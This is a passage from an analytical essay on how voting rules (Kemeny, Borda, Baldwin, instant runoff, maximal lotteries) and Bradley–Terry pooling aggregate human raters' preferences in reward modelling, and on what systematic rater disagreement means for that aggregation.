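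Both fail under some patterns of error. Suppose the true ranking is ABC and each rater submits ABC with probability 30%, BAC with 25%, BCA with 25% and CBA with 20%. The correct ranking is the most common, but 70% of raters put B above A, so Kemeny's rule returns BAC however many raters there are. *Modal Ranking*, by Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, shows that within a very large family of rules, only the one that returns the most frequent ranking recovers the truth for every measure of distance. However, it needs an enormous number of raters. With nine outputs, the members of a small jury may well all submit different rankings, which would then be tied for most frequent.

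### Testing the assumptions

All of these results assume one true ranking. Conitzer and Sandholm apply their analysis only to votes that estimate quality, not to votes that express different preferences. Raters' judgements of language model outputs can do either. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues warn in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) that assuming a ground truth "may be fundamentally flawed" where opinions legitimately differ, and name AI alignment as an example.

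A developer cannot tell from a rule's formula whether people disagree by mistake or because they want different things. *Justifications for Generalizations of Approval Voting* (2023) cites a theorem that a rule maximises total utility for some utility function if and only if it is a maximum-likelihood estimate for some model of error. Kemeny's rule, for example, minimises the number of disagreements with the human rankings, whether those disagreements are mistakes or unmet wishes. A developer who uses it as a compromise gets the same ranking as one who uses it to correct errors, but cannot claim that the ranking is probably correct.

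Independence is also doubtful, since raters read the same instructions and persuasive falsehoods. Suppose that on four pairs out of five, each rater is right 70% of the time. On the fifth, one output contains a convincing false claim, and each rater is right only 20% of the time. Average accuracy is still 60%, as in the earlier calculations, but as the jury grows, the majority becomes nearly certain to be right on the four pairs and wrong on the fifth, so its accuracy levels off at 80%. *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited* (2022) describes independence across rankings as a strong assumption that is difficult to relax, even in theoretical work.

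Unequal reliability is easier to handle, at least when developers know how reliable each rater is. The derivation then multiplies each rater's disagreements by ln(p/(1−p)), where p is that rater's probability of being right. A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one 90% rater outweighs five 60% raters but not six. This weighting gives up the principle that every rater counts equally. Doing so is sensible for correcting mistakes but much less so for settling differences in values.

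Some raters may submit arbitrary rankings, out of carelessness or malice. *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2021) studies this problem when the other raters' rankings follow a Mallows model. If a method uses each rater's preferences on only a small, fixed number of outputs, its error can grow with the square root of the total number of outputs. Full rankings avoid this, which is a reason to collect them when there are many outputs.

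### Two opposed groups

Assuming that there is a single true ranking does the most harm when the assumption is wrong. Suppose 60 of 100 raters submit ABC, 40 submit CBA, and nobody has made a mistake. A ranking that differs from ABC on d pairs differs from CBA on the other 3−d, so its total swap distance is 60d + 40(3−d), or 120 + 20d. This is smallest when d is 0, so Kemeny's rule returns ABC, and each pair switched to match the smaller group adds 20 to the total. The rule would also return ABC if the split were 51 to 49.

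As an estimate of a single true ranking, the result looks extremely secure. With p at 0.6, Condorcet's model makes ABC about 37 billion times as likely as CBA. With 1,000 raters in the same proportions, the ratio has 106 digits. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that there is one true ranking, when each of these rankings is exactly what one group wants.

If members of each group also make random errors, the same thing happens but takes more raters. Suppose a large population contains the two groups in the same proportions, and each member puts A and B in their own group's order 80% of the time. A rater drawn at random then puts A above B with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56%. The majority on this pair sides with the larger group about 73% of the time with 25 raters and about 89% with 101. With 1,000 raters, Kemeny's rule returns ABC more than 99% of the time. A developer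 who assumes one true ranking would conclude that the raters are barely better than chance, although they give their own group's order 80% of the time.

Repeating the process would not reveal the mistake. Berker and colleagues propose splitting the raters at random into two halves and choosing the rule that gives the most similar results for both. With enough raters, both halves would produce ABC, so Kemeny's rule would score almost perfectly on consistency. Weighting raters by estimated reliability could make matters worse. If developers measured reliability by agreement with the merged ranking, the 40 raters in the smaller group would appear wrong on every pair, and the weighting formula would count their rankings in reverse.

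Full rankings can reveal the problem. If there were one truth and p were 0.6, about 63% of raters would submit a ranking other than ABC or CBA, but in the error-free example none do. Separate comparisons hide most of this evidence, because they would show 60–40 splits on all three pairs, while the single-truth model predicts 60–40 on two pairs and 66–34 on the third.

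## When disagreement is systematic

The example of two opposed groups rests on the assumption that nobody had made a mistake. Developers with real raters have to check whether this is true. They can call a disagreement systematic if it persists when the same raters judge the same outputs again and is predictable from who the raters are or which criterion they apply.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes systematic disagreement from other disagreement by its cause, but causes are hard to observe, so repeating a question is an easier test.

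In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) split the error in a label into the difficulty of the item, the rater's stable tendency, and passing noise such as tiredness. A single label mixes the rater's tendency with the noise, and repeated labels help separate them. In one of their illustrations, a rater who lacks medical knowledge twice marks a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures as false. This disagreement persists and the rater's background predicts it, but it is still a mistake, so stable disagreement doesn't prove that raters hold different values.

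Raters may also understand the task differently. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Clearer instructions might remove that disagreement, and developers should try them before applying a merging rule.

### Why ordinary data hide it

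In the necklace example, the pooled fit scored the short output, X, higher than the long one, Y, by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap is the same whether 60% of raters always prefer X and the rest always prefer Y, or every rater prefers X 60% of the time. More anonymous labels would make the estimate of the gap more precise but would not distinguish between these two populations.

Asking raters twice separates the two populations. Let q be a rater's chance of preferring X on any one occasion. The rater gives the same answer twice with probability q² + (1 − q)². Averaging this over all raters, and subtracting the chance that two different raters agree, gives

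agreement with oneself − agreement with others = 2 × variance of q

If raters differ only by chance, they all have the same q and the gap is zero. The gap widens as their leanings differ more.

| Population | Labels for X | Same rater agrees on a repeat | Two raters agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% always prefer X, 40% always prefer Y | 60% | 100% | 52% |
| Every rater prefers X 60% of the time | 60% | 52% | 52% |
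| Groups of 60% and 40%, whose members follow their group's preference 80% of the time | 56% | 68% | 51% |

The last row uses the noisy groups from the previous section. Their members change their answers about a third of the time, even though the difference between the groups is fixed. A moderate repeat rate therefore doesn't prove that disagreement is random.

Developers rarely have such repeats. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) treats one label per comparison, as in most of InstructGPT's data, as the usual practice. Recording which rater gave which label would help even without exact repeats, because someone who picked the shorter output on ten prompts will probably pick the shorter one on the eleventh. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a language-inference task, where several annotations by the same rater show that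 rater's habits more reliably than a single annotation, which mostly mixes them with the item's content.

Filtering can also remove disagreement from the data before training begins. The original release of HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated outputs, left out the pairs on which raters disagreed most.

### What studies of raters have found

For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues recovered the individual labels behind HelpSteer2 and a second dataset, MultiPref. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of 10,000 pairs of outputs, and they disagreed about which output was better in 39% of pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters compared each of 12,000 pairs, and they disagreed in 24%. Both figures exclude pairs on which no rater had more than a slight preference.

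Three of the researchers then read 50 of the disputed pairs from each dataset and recorded why raters might have disagreed. They could record several reasons for the same pair.

| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
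| Errors in an output | 14% | 24% |

Style or an ambiguous prompt played a part in more than 75% of the disagreements, and the team concluded that most disagreements come from individual preferences. That is plausible, but the team classified them by reading the outputs and didn't ask the raters to judge again. A rater who picked the longer output might pick the shorter one another day. An error in an output also doesn't mean that a rater made a mistake, since raters may all notice the error and differ over how much it matters.

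In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) looked directly for differences in values by surveying representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in total. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four outputs per prompt. The researchers selected three of the four to represent contrasting values, such as a religious or traditional outlook, a secular one, and a balance between them. Preferences varied widely within every country, so nationality alone would be a poor guide to what a rater wants. However, each person's position was an average over a limited number of choices, and random choices would also make these averages differ between people, so the survey is better evidence that preferences vary than that each person's preferences are stable.

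The same study found that common datasets give raters little opportunity to disagree about values. When 21 language models answered the prompts in English, their outputs matched only 41% of participants' preferences. On average, 15% of sets of four outputs sampled in the usual way included a traditional one. Raters who want a traditional answer cannot show it if no output offers one. Asking a model for four outputs that represent diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional output to 60%. The team used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons and more than 2,500 sets of outputs that at least ten people rated.

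The main counter-evidence comes from Ghafouri and colleagues, who searched PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models, for near-identical exchanges that the same person had scored more than once. In 136 of 683 such pairs (20%), the scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One rater gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Among the 44 inconsistent cases in which the exchange was exactly the same, the researchers classified 25 (57%) as non-attitudes, meaning that the rater had no real preference to report, and attributed another 14 to preferences that the rater had made up on the spot. These figures describe only inconsistent ratings, so the 57% can't be applied to disagreement in general.

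In PluriHarms, raters score how harmful prompts are. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for instructions on overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Dropping inconsistent raters gives stricter raters more weight. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, and filtering out the highly inconsistent ones reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale itself may explain part of the link between consistency and strictness, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so developers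 can't avoid the problem by recruiting different people.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) comes closest to testing this directly on pairs of outputs. Its participants compared answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, and three days later ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same output 68% of the time, with a rate of 74% where they had called one output much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. Some of the changes may have been moves to "about the same", and with so few repeats the margin of error is at least 11 points either way. Taken at face value, 68% is the rate we would expect if raters chose their favourite 80% of the time, as in the last row of the table of populations.

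None of these studies measured both how often raters agreed with themselves and how often they agreed with each other on the same outputs, so none shows what share of disagreement is systematic. They do suggest where to expect systematic disagreement. Raters repeat strong preferences more reliably than slight ones, and differences over length, format and taste have recognisable reasons, whereas scores for a bare greeting are largely noise. A jury could measure the systematic share by judging one prompt in twenty a second time, which would add 5% more judgments.

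### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues group all these sources of disagreement under "hidden context", which is anything that affects a rater's judgement but is missing from the reward model's input. They write the utility of an output x as u(x, z), where z is the hidden context, such as the rater's identity, the criterion the rater applied, the day of the week or a momentary lapse. The pooled fit depends only on how often raters prefer one output to another, averaged over z, so a momentary lapse affects the rewards in the same way as a lasting conviction.

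Averaging over comparisons can lose information about how strongly people prefer an option, as the Pell Grant example shows. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 80% of the chatbot's users are well off and value information about the grant at 0.4 and other content at 0.5. The remaining 20% are poor and value the grant information at 1 and other content at 0. If everyone chooses what they value more, 80% choose the other content, and the pooled fit puts it ahead by ln(80/20), or about 1.39. But the grant information has the higher average utility, 0.52 against 0.40. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting rewards to raters' utilities by least squares would recover these averages. In practice, that means asking raters for scores, which can be very noisy, as with the greeting that scored 10, 50 and 100.

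The criterion behind a comparison can be hidden from a reward model even when the developers chose it. In Anthropic's public preference dataset, raters judged helpfulness in some comparisons and harmlessness in others. Siththaranjan and colleagues used this mixture to train a reward model that predicts a range of possible scores for each output instead of one number. The training data did not include the criterion for each comparison, but the predicted ranges were wide where the two criteria conflicted. Penalising outputs with wide ranges also made the model much less likely to favour outputs obtained through jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training.

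### How much welfare merging can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how far an alignment method can fall short when raters differ. Each rater has a utility between 0 and 1 for every output and follows their own Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of choosing X over Y is a logistic function of s × (utility of X − utility of Y). A higher s means that raters more reliably choose the output with the higher utility. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that raters may get only half the average utility they could have had.

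Some loss of welfare is unavoidable. Let s be 5, and suppose that about 20% of raters value output A at 1 and all other outputs at 0, while the other 80% value A at 0 and all other outputs at 0.1. The minority almost always choose A, but the majority reject it only 62% of the time because they see little difference between the outputs. A then wins about half its comparisons (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.38 ≈ 0.50), and so does every other output. The win rates therefore don't distinguish A from the others, although its average utility is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08. If there are many outputs, any method will almost always miss A and achieve only 40% of the highest possible average utility.

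With one comparison per rater and many outputs, no method can guarantee a distortion below (s/2) × (1 + e^−s)/(1 − e^−s), however many raters take part. Several comparisons from each rater could in principle reveal the minority, since the same people would keep choosing A. But the limit still applies to any method, including the pooled fit, that gives little weight to an output that loses a majority vote against every other output.

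Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit exactly. It trains the language model to produce a random mix of outputs that no other mix beats on average in pairwise comparisons. As Hollender and Kraiczy note, the method coincides with maximal lotteries, a voting rule that Fishburn described in 1984. In the 23-rater cycle, A led B by 1, B led C by 3 and C led A by 7. The maximal lottery for this cycle produces B with probability 7/11, A with 3/11 and C with 1/11, and each output wins as often as it loses against this mix.

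| s | Chance of choosing an output worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee, which Nash learning reaches | Upper limit for the pooled fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The last column applies only if training may move the language model any distance from its starting point. When the model has to stay close, the pooled fit can do far worse. In one example, s is still 5, 4% of raters value B at 1 and both A and C at 0, and the other 96% value C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0. If nearly every comparison involves C, the rewards of A and B depend almost entirely on how often they beat C. B wins 4.6% of those comparisons and A wins 3.7%, so B gets the higher reward. If the starting model almost never produces C, training can't make C common, so it mostly shifts probability from A to B, even though A's average utility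 is 0.19 and B's is 0.04. Gölz and colleagues prove that losses of this kind can grow exponentially with s. Nash learning keeps its guarantee here, because it requires only that no permitted mix beat the one it chooses.

These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that real preference data come close to them. The calculation also treats a utility of 1 as worth the same to everyone. Some people would reject that comparison, or object to judging a policy by its average when a minority does badly. The results still undermine the defence that pooling at least satisfies people on average.

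### Three aims for a merger

Dai and Fleisig divide reward modelling into generalising raters' preferences to new outputs and deciding how to aggregate them. They observe that research had dealt almost entirely with generalising. How to aggregate depends on the developer's aim, which might be to estimate a truth, strike a fair compromise or keep several rewards side by side. These aims diverge widely in the profile where 60 raters rank ABC and 40 rank CBA.

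If one ranking is correct, the likelihood argument for Kemeny's rule implies that it is overwhelmingly likely to be ABC. Trying to find the correct ranking makes sense when outputs differ in factual accuracy.

Choosing a compromise requires knowing how strongly people prefer each option, which rankings don't record. Suppose everyone values their first choice at 1 and their last at 0. If both groups value B at 0.8, the averages are 0.8 for B, 0.6 for A and 0.4 for C, and the best compromise by average utility is BAC. If they value B at only 0.3, the best compromise is ACB. Kemeny's rule and the pooled fit return ABC in both cases. Developers could instead define fairness as giving each group influence in proportion to its size, which requires a different kind of rule. A compromise makes sense where everyone has to live with the same policy, such as which dangerous requests a language model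 refuses.

Keeping several rewards means giving ABC to one group and CBA to the other, so that nobody's ranking has to yield.

### The case for not merging

Elections merge preferences because a town can have only one mayor, but a language model can write a short answer for one user and a long one for the next. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) give a simple example in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. Half of users value output A at 1 and B at 0, and the other half do the reverse. Any policy that treats all users alike, including one that picks between A and B at random, has an average utility of 1/2. A policy that identifies each user's group and gives it its favourite has an average utility of 1. No merging rule can raise the average above 1/2, because the loss comes from treating all users alike.

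Users belong to several groups at once. Someone may be a student, a Brazilian and a programmer, and K overlapping groups can produce up to 2^K combinations, most of them with little data. Brodkey and colleagues propose keeping one mix of outputs for each group. When a rater makes a comparison, the method combines the mixes of all the rater's groups and updates them from that one answer. With enough data, every group gets the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population, measured against the best fixed policy for that group. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite output, the group's distortion approaches 1, which is the value for no loss.

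One experiment tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, against 1.28 under Nash learning, so it received about 93% of the welfare its best fixed policy would have given it, compared with 78%. Coffee is an easy case, with four options and fairly settled tastes. The other experiment used answers to a question, but a language model generated the ratings.

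A less demanding approach keeps one reward model but has it predict a distribution of scores, as in Siththaranjan and colleagues' experiment. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models favoured one output about as decisively on disputed pairs as on pairs where raters agreed, even when trained on every rater's label. Their distributional model was better at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones, improving by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the reward model predicts disagreement, a developer could have the language model ask, for example, whether the user wants a short answer or a detailed one, without needing to know the user's group in advance.

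Randomised policies spread probability across outputs when majority preferences form a cycle, but they don't always give minorities a share. If one output beats all others by majority, the maximal lottery always produces it, however large the minority. In the necklace example, where 60% prefer the short output, everyone gets the short output. Nash learning limits the loss of average welfare but doesn't reserve anything for smaller groups. Xiao and colleagues argue that axioms should apply to the distribution of outputs, because that is what a language model produces. One of their proposed axioms requires fairness across subgroups, and standard RLHF doesn't satisfy it.

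Keeping several rewards also has drawbacks. The method of Brodkey and colleagues requires each user's group memberships during training and whenever the language model answers, which may mean recording income, religion or politics. Small groups also need a lot of data, because the guarantee depends on how many raters each group contributes. For a group that makes up 5% of the population, the total sample must be 20 times as large as the one that would give the same precision for the whole population. If the group's answers are partly noise, a separate reward may fit that noise.

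Users do not always prefer outputs personalised with facts about them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants compared outputs that drew on stored facts about them with outputs that did not. Under ordinary instructions, they preferred the personalised output 39% of the time and the unpersonalised one 42%, with the rest ties. When the instructions told the language model to personalise as much as possible, the figures were 35% and 49%. These language models inferred what a user would want from stored facts and had not learned from the preferences of similar users, so the result is stronger evidence against careless personalisation than against group-specific rewards.

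Some outputs also affect people other than the user. If someone wants instructions for disabling a reactor's safety controls, the neighbours have a stake in the answer, and a separate reward for such users would ignore them. Even on private matters, groups are rarely unanimous. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found wide differences within all five countries they surveyed, so a developer who trained a separate reward for each country would still have to merge conflicting judgements within each one.

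## Respecting pairwise majorities

Developers who do merge rankings can look first at which output the majority prefers in each pair. An output is a Condorcet winner if, for every other output, a majority of raters prefers it to that output. The Condorcet guarantee requires a rule to rank such a winner first. If the majority preferences on all pairs form a ranking, pairwise majority consistency requires the rule to return that ranking.

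Xiao and colleagues list pairwise majority consistency and ranking the Condorcet winner first as separate axioms, and neither implies the other. Suppose three raters submit ABCD, ACDB and ADBC. A is the Condorcet winner, but the majorities on B, C and D form a cycle, so pairwise majority consistency requires nothing here, and a rule could put A last without violating it. A rule could also always put the Condorcet winner first but order the rest against the majorities.

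Pairwise majority consistency stops applying if the majority preferences contain any cycle. Xiao and colleagues report that even with three raters, the chance of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of outputs grows. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) makes a similar claim about a growing number of raters, but that cannot hold for every number of outputs. If three raters rank three outputs at random, 12 of the 216 possible profiles are cycles, or 5.6%, and this share levels off at about 9% as the number of raters grows. Both guarantees will therefore often apply to a jury ranking a handful of outputs.

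### Which rules meet them

Kemeny's rule meets both. A ranking that sides with the majority on every pair has the fewest possible disagreements on each pair, and therefore the smallest total. The Condorcet guarantee holds because moving a Condorcet winner from a lower place to the top changes only its pairs with the outputs that were above it, and more raters agree with the new order on each of those pairs. The move lowers the total, so a ranking that puts the Condorcet winner below first place cannot be Kemeny's.

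When majority preferences form a cycle, Kemeny's rule has to go against at least one majority, which can be large. Phung and Hamel (2023) prove in *Optimal majority rules and quantitative Condorcet properties of setwise Kemeny voting schemes* that with m outputs, the rule always ranks X above Y if more than 1 − 1/m of the raters prefer X to Y, which is 87.5% for eight outputs. For some sets of rankings of eight outputs, 75% of raters prefer X to Y, but every Kemeny ranking still puts Y higher.

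Baldwin's rule meets only the Condorcet guarantee. Suppose n raters have ranked the k outputs that remain. Each pair of outputs contributes n points to the total Borda score, so the average score is n(k−1)/2. A Condorcet winner gets more than n/2 points against each of its k−1 rivals, so its score is above the average. Baldwin's rule removes the output with the lowest score, which cannot be above the average, so it never removes the Condorcet winner. The same argument applies in the next round because the Condorcet winner still beats all its remaining rivals.

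In *Recursive Borda Aggregation*, Goto and Nakada (2026) score each output by adding up its margins over all its rivals. These sums rank the outputs in the same order as the Borda score and always average zero. A Condorcet winner has a positive margin over every rival, so its sum is positive and therefore above average. In the profile of 12 raters (5 ACB, 4 BCA and 3 CBA), the sums are +6 for C, −2 for B and −4 for A.

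The same scores can make Baldwin's rule misorder outputs below first place. Suppose three raters rank the outputs ABC and two rank them CAB. Majorities prefer A to B by 5–0, A to C by 3–2 and B to C by 3–2, so pairwise majority consistency requires ABC. But B's 5–0 loss to A leaves it with a Borda score of 3, against 4 for C. Baldwin's rule therefore drops B first and returns ACB, which places C second although it loses to both other outputs.

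Instant runoff and Coombs' rule meet neither guarantee. With the 12 raters, C beats both rivals and the majorities form the ranking CBA, but instant runoff returns BAC. Coombs' rule gets that profile right but fails on this one:

- 2 raters submit ABC, 2 ACB and 3 BCA.
- A has three last places, and B and C have two each, so Coombs' rule drops A.
- B then beats C by 5–2, and the result is BCA.

Four of the seven raters put A first, and Coombs' rule puts it last. The majorities here form the ranking ABC.

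| Rule | Condorcet winner first | Pairwise majority consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | Yes | Yes |
| Baldwin | Yes | No |
| Instant runoff | No | No |
| Coombs | No | No |
| Pooled Bradley–Terry fit | No | No |

Freeman and colleagues prove that among rules that eliminate one output at a time by awarding points for positions, Baldwin's is the only one that always ranks a Condorcet winner first. A different points system would therefore not fix the elimination rules. Baldwin's rule uses Borda points, and the proof above works because these add up to a count of pairwise wins.

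The pooled fit, which ranks outputs by Borda score without eliminating any, gives a weaker guarantee. It never puts a Condorcet winner last, because such an output scores above average, and it never puts an output that loses to every other first, because that output scores below average. *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules* (2026) notes that Borda is the only way of awarding points for positions in a single count that always avoids choosing such a loser.

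### The compromise that instant runoff drops

A natural interpretation of the 12-rater profile is that the raters disagree about output length. Five prefer A, which is long, four prefer B, which is short, and three prefer C, which is of medium length.

Condorcet winners often look like this when outputs differ along one dimension, such as length, and each rater prefers the output closest to their ideal. If we order the raters by the length they want, the middle rater's favourite beats any longer output, because the middle rater and everyone who wants something shorter prefer it. The same reasoning applies to any shorter output. With 12 raters, the sixth and seventh share the middle, and both want C.

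An output in the middle may get few first places because raters on either side have their own favourites, so instant runoff can remove it early. This may partly explain why instant runoff's ranking was so far from Kemeny's when Boehmer and colleagues placed raters and outputs on a line. If developers turned the instant runoff ranking into rewards, they would train the language model away from medium-length answers and towards short ones, which five of the 12 raters like least.

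Instant runoff elects B, although raters prefer C to B by 8–4. A defender of instant runoff could reply that first places show enthusiasm and that C may be mediocre. This is possible, since the nine raters who put C second might find it nearly as good as their favourite or barely better than their last choice. But the rankings contain no evidence that the four who prefer B care more than the eight who prefer C.

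### Fifty-one against forty-nine

The Condorcet guarantee can rule out a compromise. Suppose 51 raters submit the ranking ABC and 49 submit BCA. A beats both B and C by 51–49, so A is the Condorcet winner, although 49 raters put it last. The compromise is B, which nobody puts last and everyone prefers to C.

Kemeny's rule returns ABC with 98 disagreements, just ahead of BAC with 100. All three elimination rules drop C first, because it has no first places, the most last places (51) and the lowest Borda score. A then beats B by two raters, so they also return ABC.

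The Borda scores are 149 for B, 102 for A and 49 for C, so the pooled Bradley–Terry fit returns the ranking BAC. It puts B's reward about 0.71 above A's, which implies that 67% of raters prefer B to A, but only 49% do. If the developers deleted C and refitted the model, A's reward would be 0.04 above B's.

*Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) describes this pattern in general terms, where one option narrowly wins all its contests and another narrowly loses to it but beats the rest by a wide margin. Many people would choose the second option, B, and anyone who insists on the Condorcet guarantee has to explain why they shouldn't.

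### The argument for the guarantee

The case for A rests on three premises:

1. **Majorities have authority.** If A and B were the only outputs, the developers should follow the majority and put A first.
2. **Strength of preference is unknown.** The rankings give no usable evidence that the 49 raters care more about this choice than the 51.
3. **Irrelevant outputs should not decide.** Whether A belongs above B depends on how raters compare A with B, and adding C should not reverse the answer.

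Now suppose a rule ranks B first, and therefore above A, though a majority prefers A to B. This would be wrong if A and B were the only outputs, because the majority should decide between them, and adding C does not justify it. We also have no evidence that those who prefer B feel more strongly. The same argument applies to any other output that a rule might rank above a Condorcet winner. Applied to every pair, it also supports pairwise majority consistency.

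Majority rule is generally accepted for choosing between two options. Borda himself, in the paper that *Mathematical derivation of an election system* (1953) quotes in translation, accepted the ordinary vote count for two candidates but attacked it for more than two. All five methods in the table follow the majority when there are only two outputs.

No ranking can follow every majority in a cycle, so defenders of the guarantee must restrict the premise about irrelevant outputs to cases where the majorities give a consistent answer. This restriction is sensible, but it makes the premise less like a basic principle and more like a rule of thumb.

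### Borda's side

The dispute between Borda and Condorcet has lasted more than two centuries. Risse (2005), in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*, credits the mathematician Donald Saari with the most vigorous and systematic defence of Borda. Barnett points out in *The French Connection* that Borda's method also has the practical advantage of never producing a cycle, because point totals can always be put in order.

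The utilitarian version of the objection starts from average welfare. Suppose every rater values their first choice at 1, their middle choice at 0.5 and their last at 0. The averages for the 100 raters are then about 0.75 for B, 0.51 for A and 0.25 for C, which are the Borda scores divided by 200. Even if the values aren't evenly spaced, B has a higher average than A unless the 51 raters value B at less than 0.04. A utilitarian can accept that nobody knows the exact strengths of the raters' preferences and still call B the much better bet.

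That calculation gives each rater the same range, from 0 to 1. If the choice matters half as much to the 49 raters, their values run only from 0 to 0.5, and A has the higher average whenever the other 51 value B below 0.52. Rankings alone don't determine which case holds.

A cautious utilitarian might even prefer the Condorcet winner. Nash learning always produces that winner when one exists and the policy is unrestricted, and it has the best possible worst-case guarantee for average welfare in the model of Gölz and colleagues. Halpern and colleagues report that when raters choose very reliably, the worst-case loss from choosing the Borda winner is at least about twice the lowest achievable. But the 51/49 profile is not obviously a worst case, and a developer who wants good results on ordinary prompts may care more about the likely outcome than about the guarantee.

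Borda's tendency to favour broadly acceptable outputs also has a drawback. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that Borda can give too little weight to an intense majority preference when another option is many people's second choice. Halpern and colleagues mention the old complaint that it favours bland options over distinctive ones. For a language model, that could mean hedged, inoffensive answers that few users would have chosen.

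Saari's argument, as Goto and Nakada summarise it, is that majority methods use only the information in pairwise comparisons, whereas Borda uses the complete rankings. To illustrate, suppose three raters submit ABC and two submit BAC, which makes A the Condorcet winner. Six more raters then arrive, two each with BAC, ACB and CBA. Their rankings place every output first twice, second twice and last twice, so it seems they should change nothing. But B now beats A by 6–5 and C by 7–4, and becomes the Condorcet winner. The Borda scores for A, B and C each rise by six, from 8, 7 and 0 to 14, 13 and 6, so A stays in front.

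The reply is that the six raters are balanced only over all three outputs. Four of them prefer B to A, and nobody would call them neutral if C were not available. Goto and Nakada make the same point about such groups, and they prove that no rule of Baldwin's type can satisfy the main condition used to argue for Borda. Young used this condition in 1974 to characterise the Borda count. It requires that if two groups each rank X at least as high as Y, the combined group does too, and ranks X strictly higher if either group did. The first five raters put A above B and the other six produce a tie, so under this condition all eleven together must rank A above B.

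The two sides therefore disagree about whether those six raters have an opinion on A and B. Risse concludes that neither side has an argument that should persuade the other, which seems right for elections. In reward modelling, one side may have a somewhat stronger case, because the outputs being ranked, unlike election candidates, did not choose to stand.

A third possibility is to change Kemeny's rule so that high places count for more. Phung and Hamel point out that ordinary Kemeny weights every pair equally, even though people often order their lower choices carelessly. They study a variant that also counts disagreements about the best output in each set of three. This variant gives up the Condorcet guarantee. An output can lose even if two thirds of raters prefer it to each rival, but it must win if three quarters do. The variant still returns ABC in the 51/49 case, so it does not help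 anyone who dislikes that result.

### What happens to the premises when disagreement is systematic

If raters differ only through independent errors, the reason to follow the majority is that it is probably right. If raters want different things, the reason has to be fairness. Each rater gets an equal say, and following the majority on a pair satisfies more raters than going against it. This is a decent reason when everybody must live with one policy, but a weak one when the split is 51–49. If two of the 51 raters switched to BCA, Kemeny's rule would return BCA, and A would fall from first place to last. The pooled fit would return BAC before and after the switch. The fairness argument also weakens if the same 51 raters win on every prompt, because the other 49 then have no influence despite their equal say.

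Developers don't know how strongly raters prefer one output to another because of the data they have, and they can partly fix this by collecting more. Halpern and colleagues describe models in which, under some conditions on how preferences are structured, two comparisons from each rater instead of one reveal what types of rater there are and how common each type is. Asking raters to pick the best of three outputs can reveal similar information, and the time they take to answer is somewhat informative too. A developer who collects such evidence and finds that the 49 raters care far more about the choice has no reason to ignore it. Until then, the premise that strength of preference is unknown holds, and it counts against confident claims for B as well as for A.

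The premise about irrelevant outputs gains the most support. The Bradley–Terry model counts everyone's preference for B over C as evidence of B's quality. But if the 51 people and the 49 people simply have different tastes, this preference shows only that the two groups agree about B and C, and both may care very little. C is also in the comparison only because a language model happened to generate it, so if developers let C decide between A and B, the result depends on their sampling procedure. The standard method's fitted rewards depend on which comparisons enter the dataset, which *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats as a key limitation.

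If there are enough raters to rule out chance, a clear conflict between the Condorcet and Borda winners shows that the Bradley–Terry model behind reward training is wrong for that prompt. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* proves that a Condorcet winner also has the highest Borda score if preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. This condition requires that if most raters prefer X to Y and most prefer Y to Z, the majority for X over Z is at least as large as the larger of the other two. Any population that fits the Bradley–Terry model meets this condition. The 51/49 profile violates it, because 51% prefer A to B and 100% prefer B to C, but only 51% prefer A to C.

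### Whose majority

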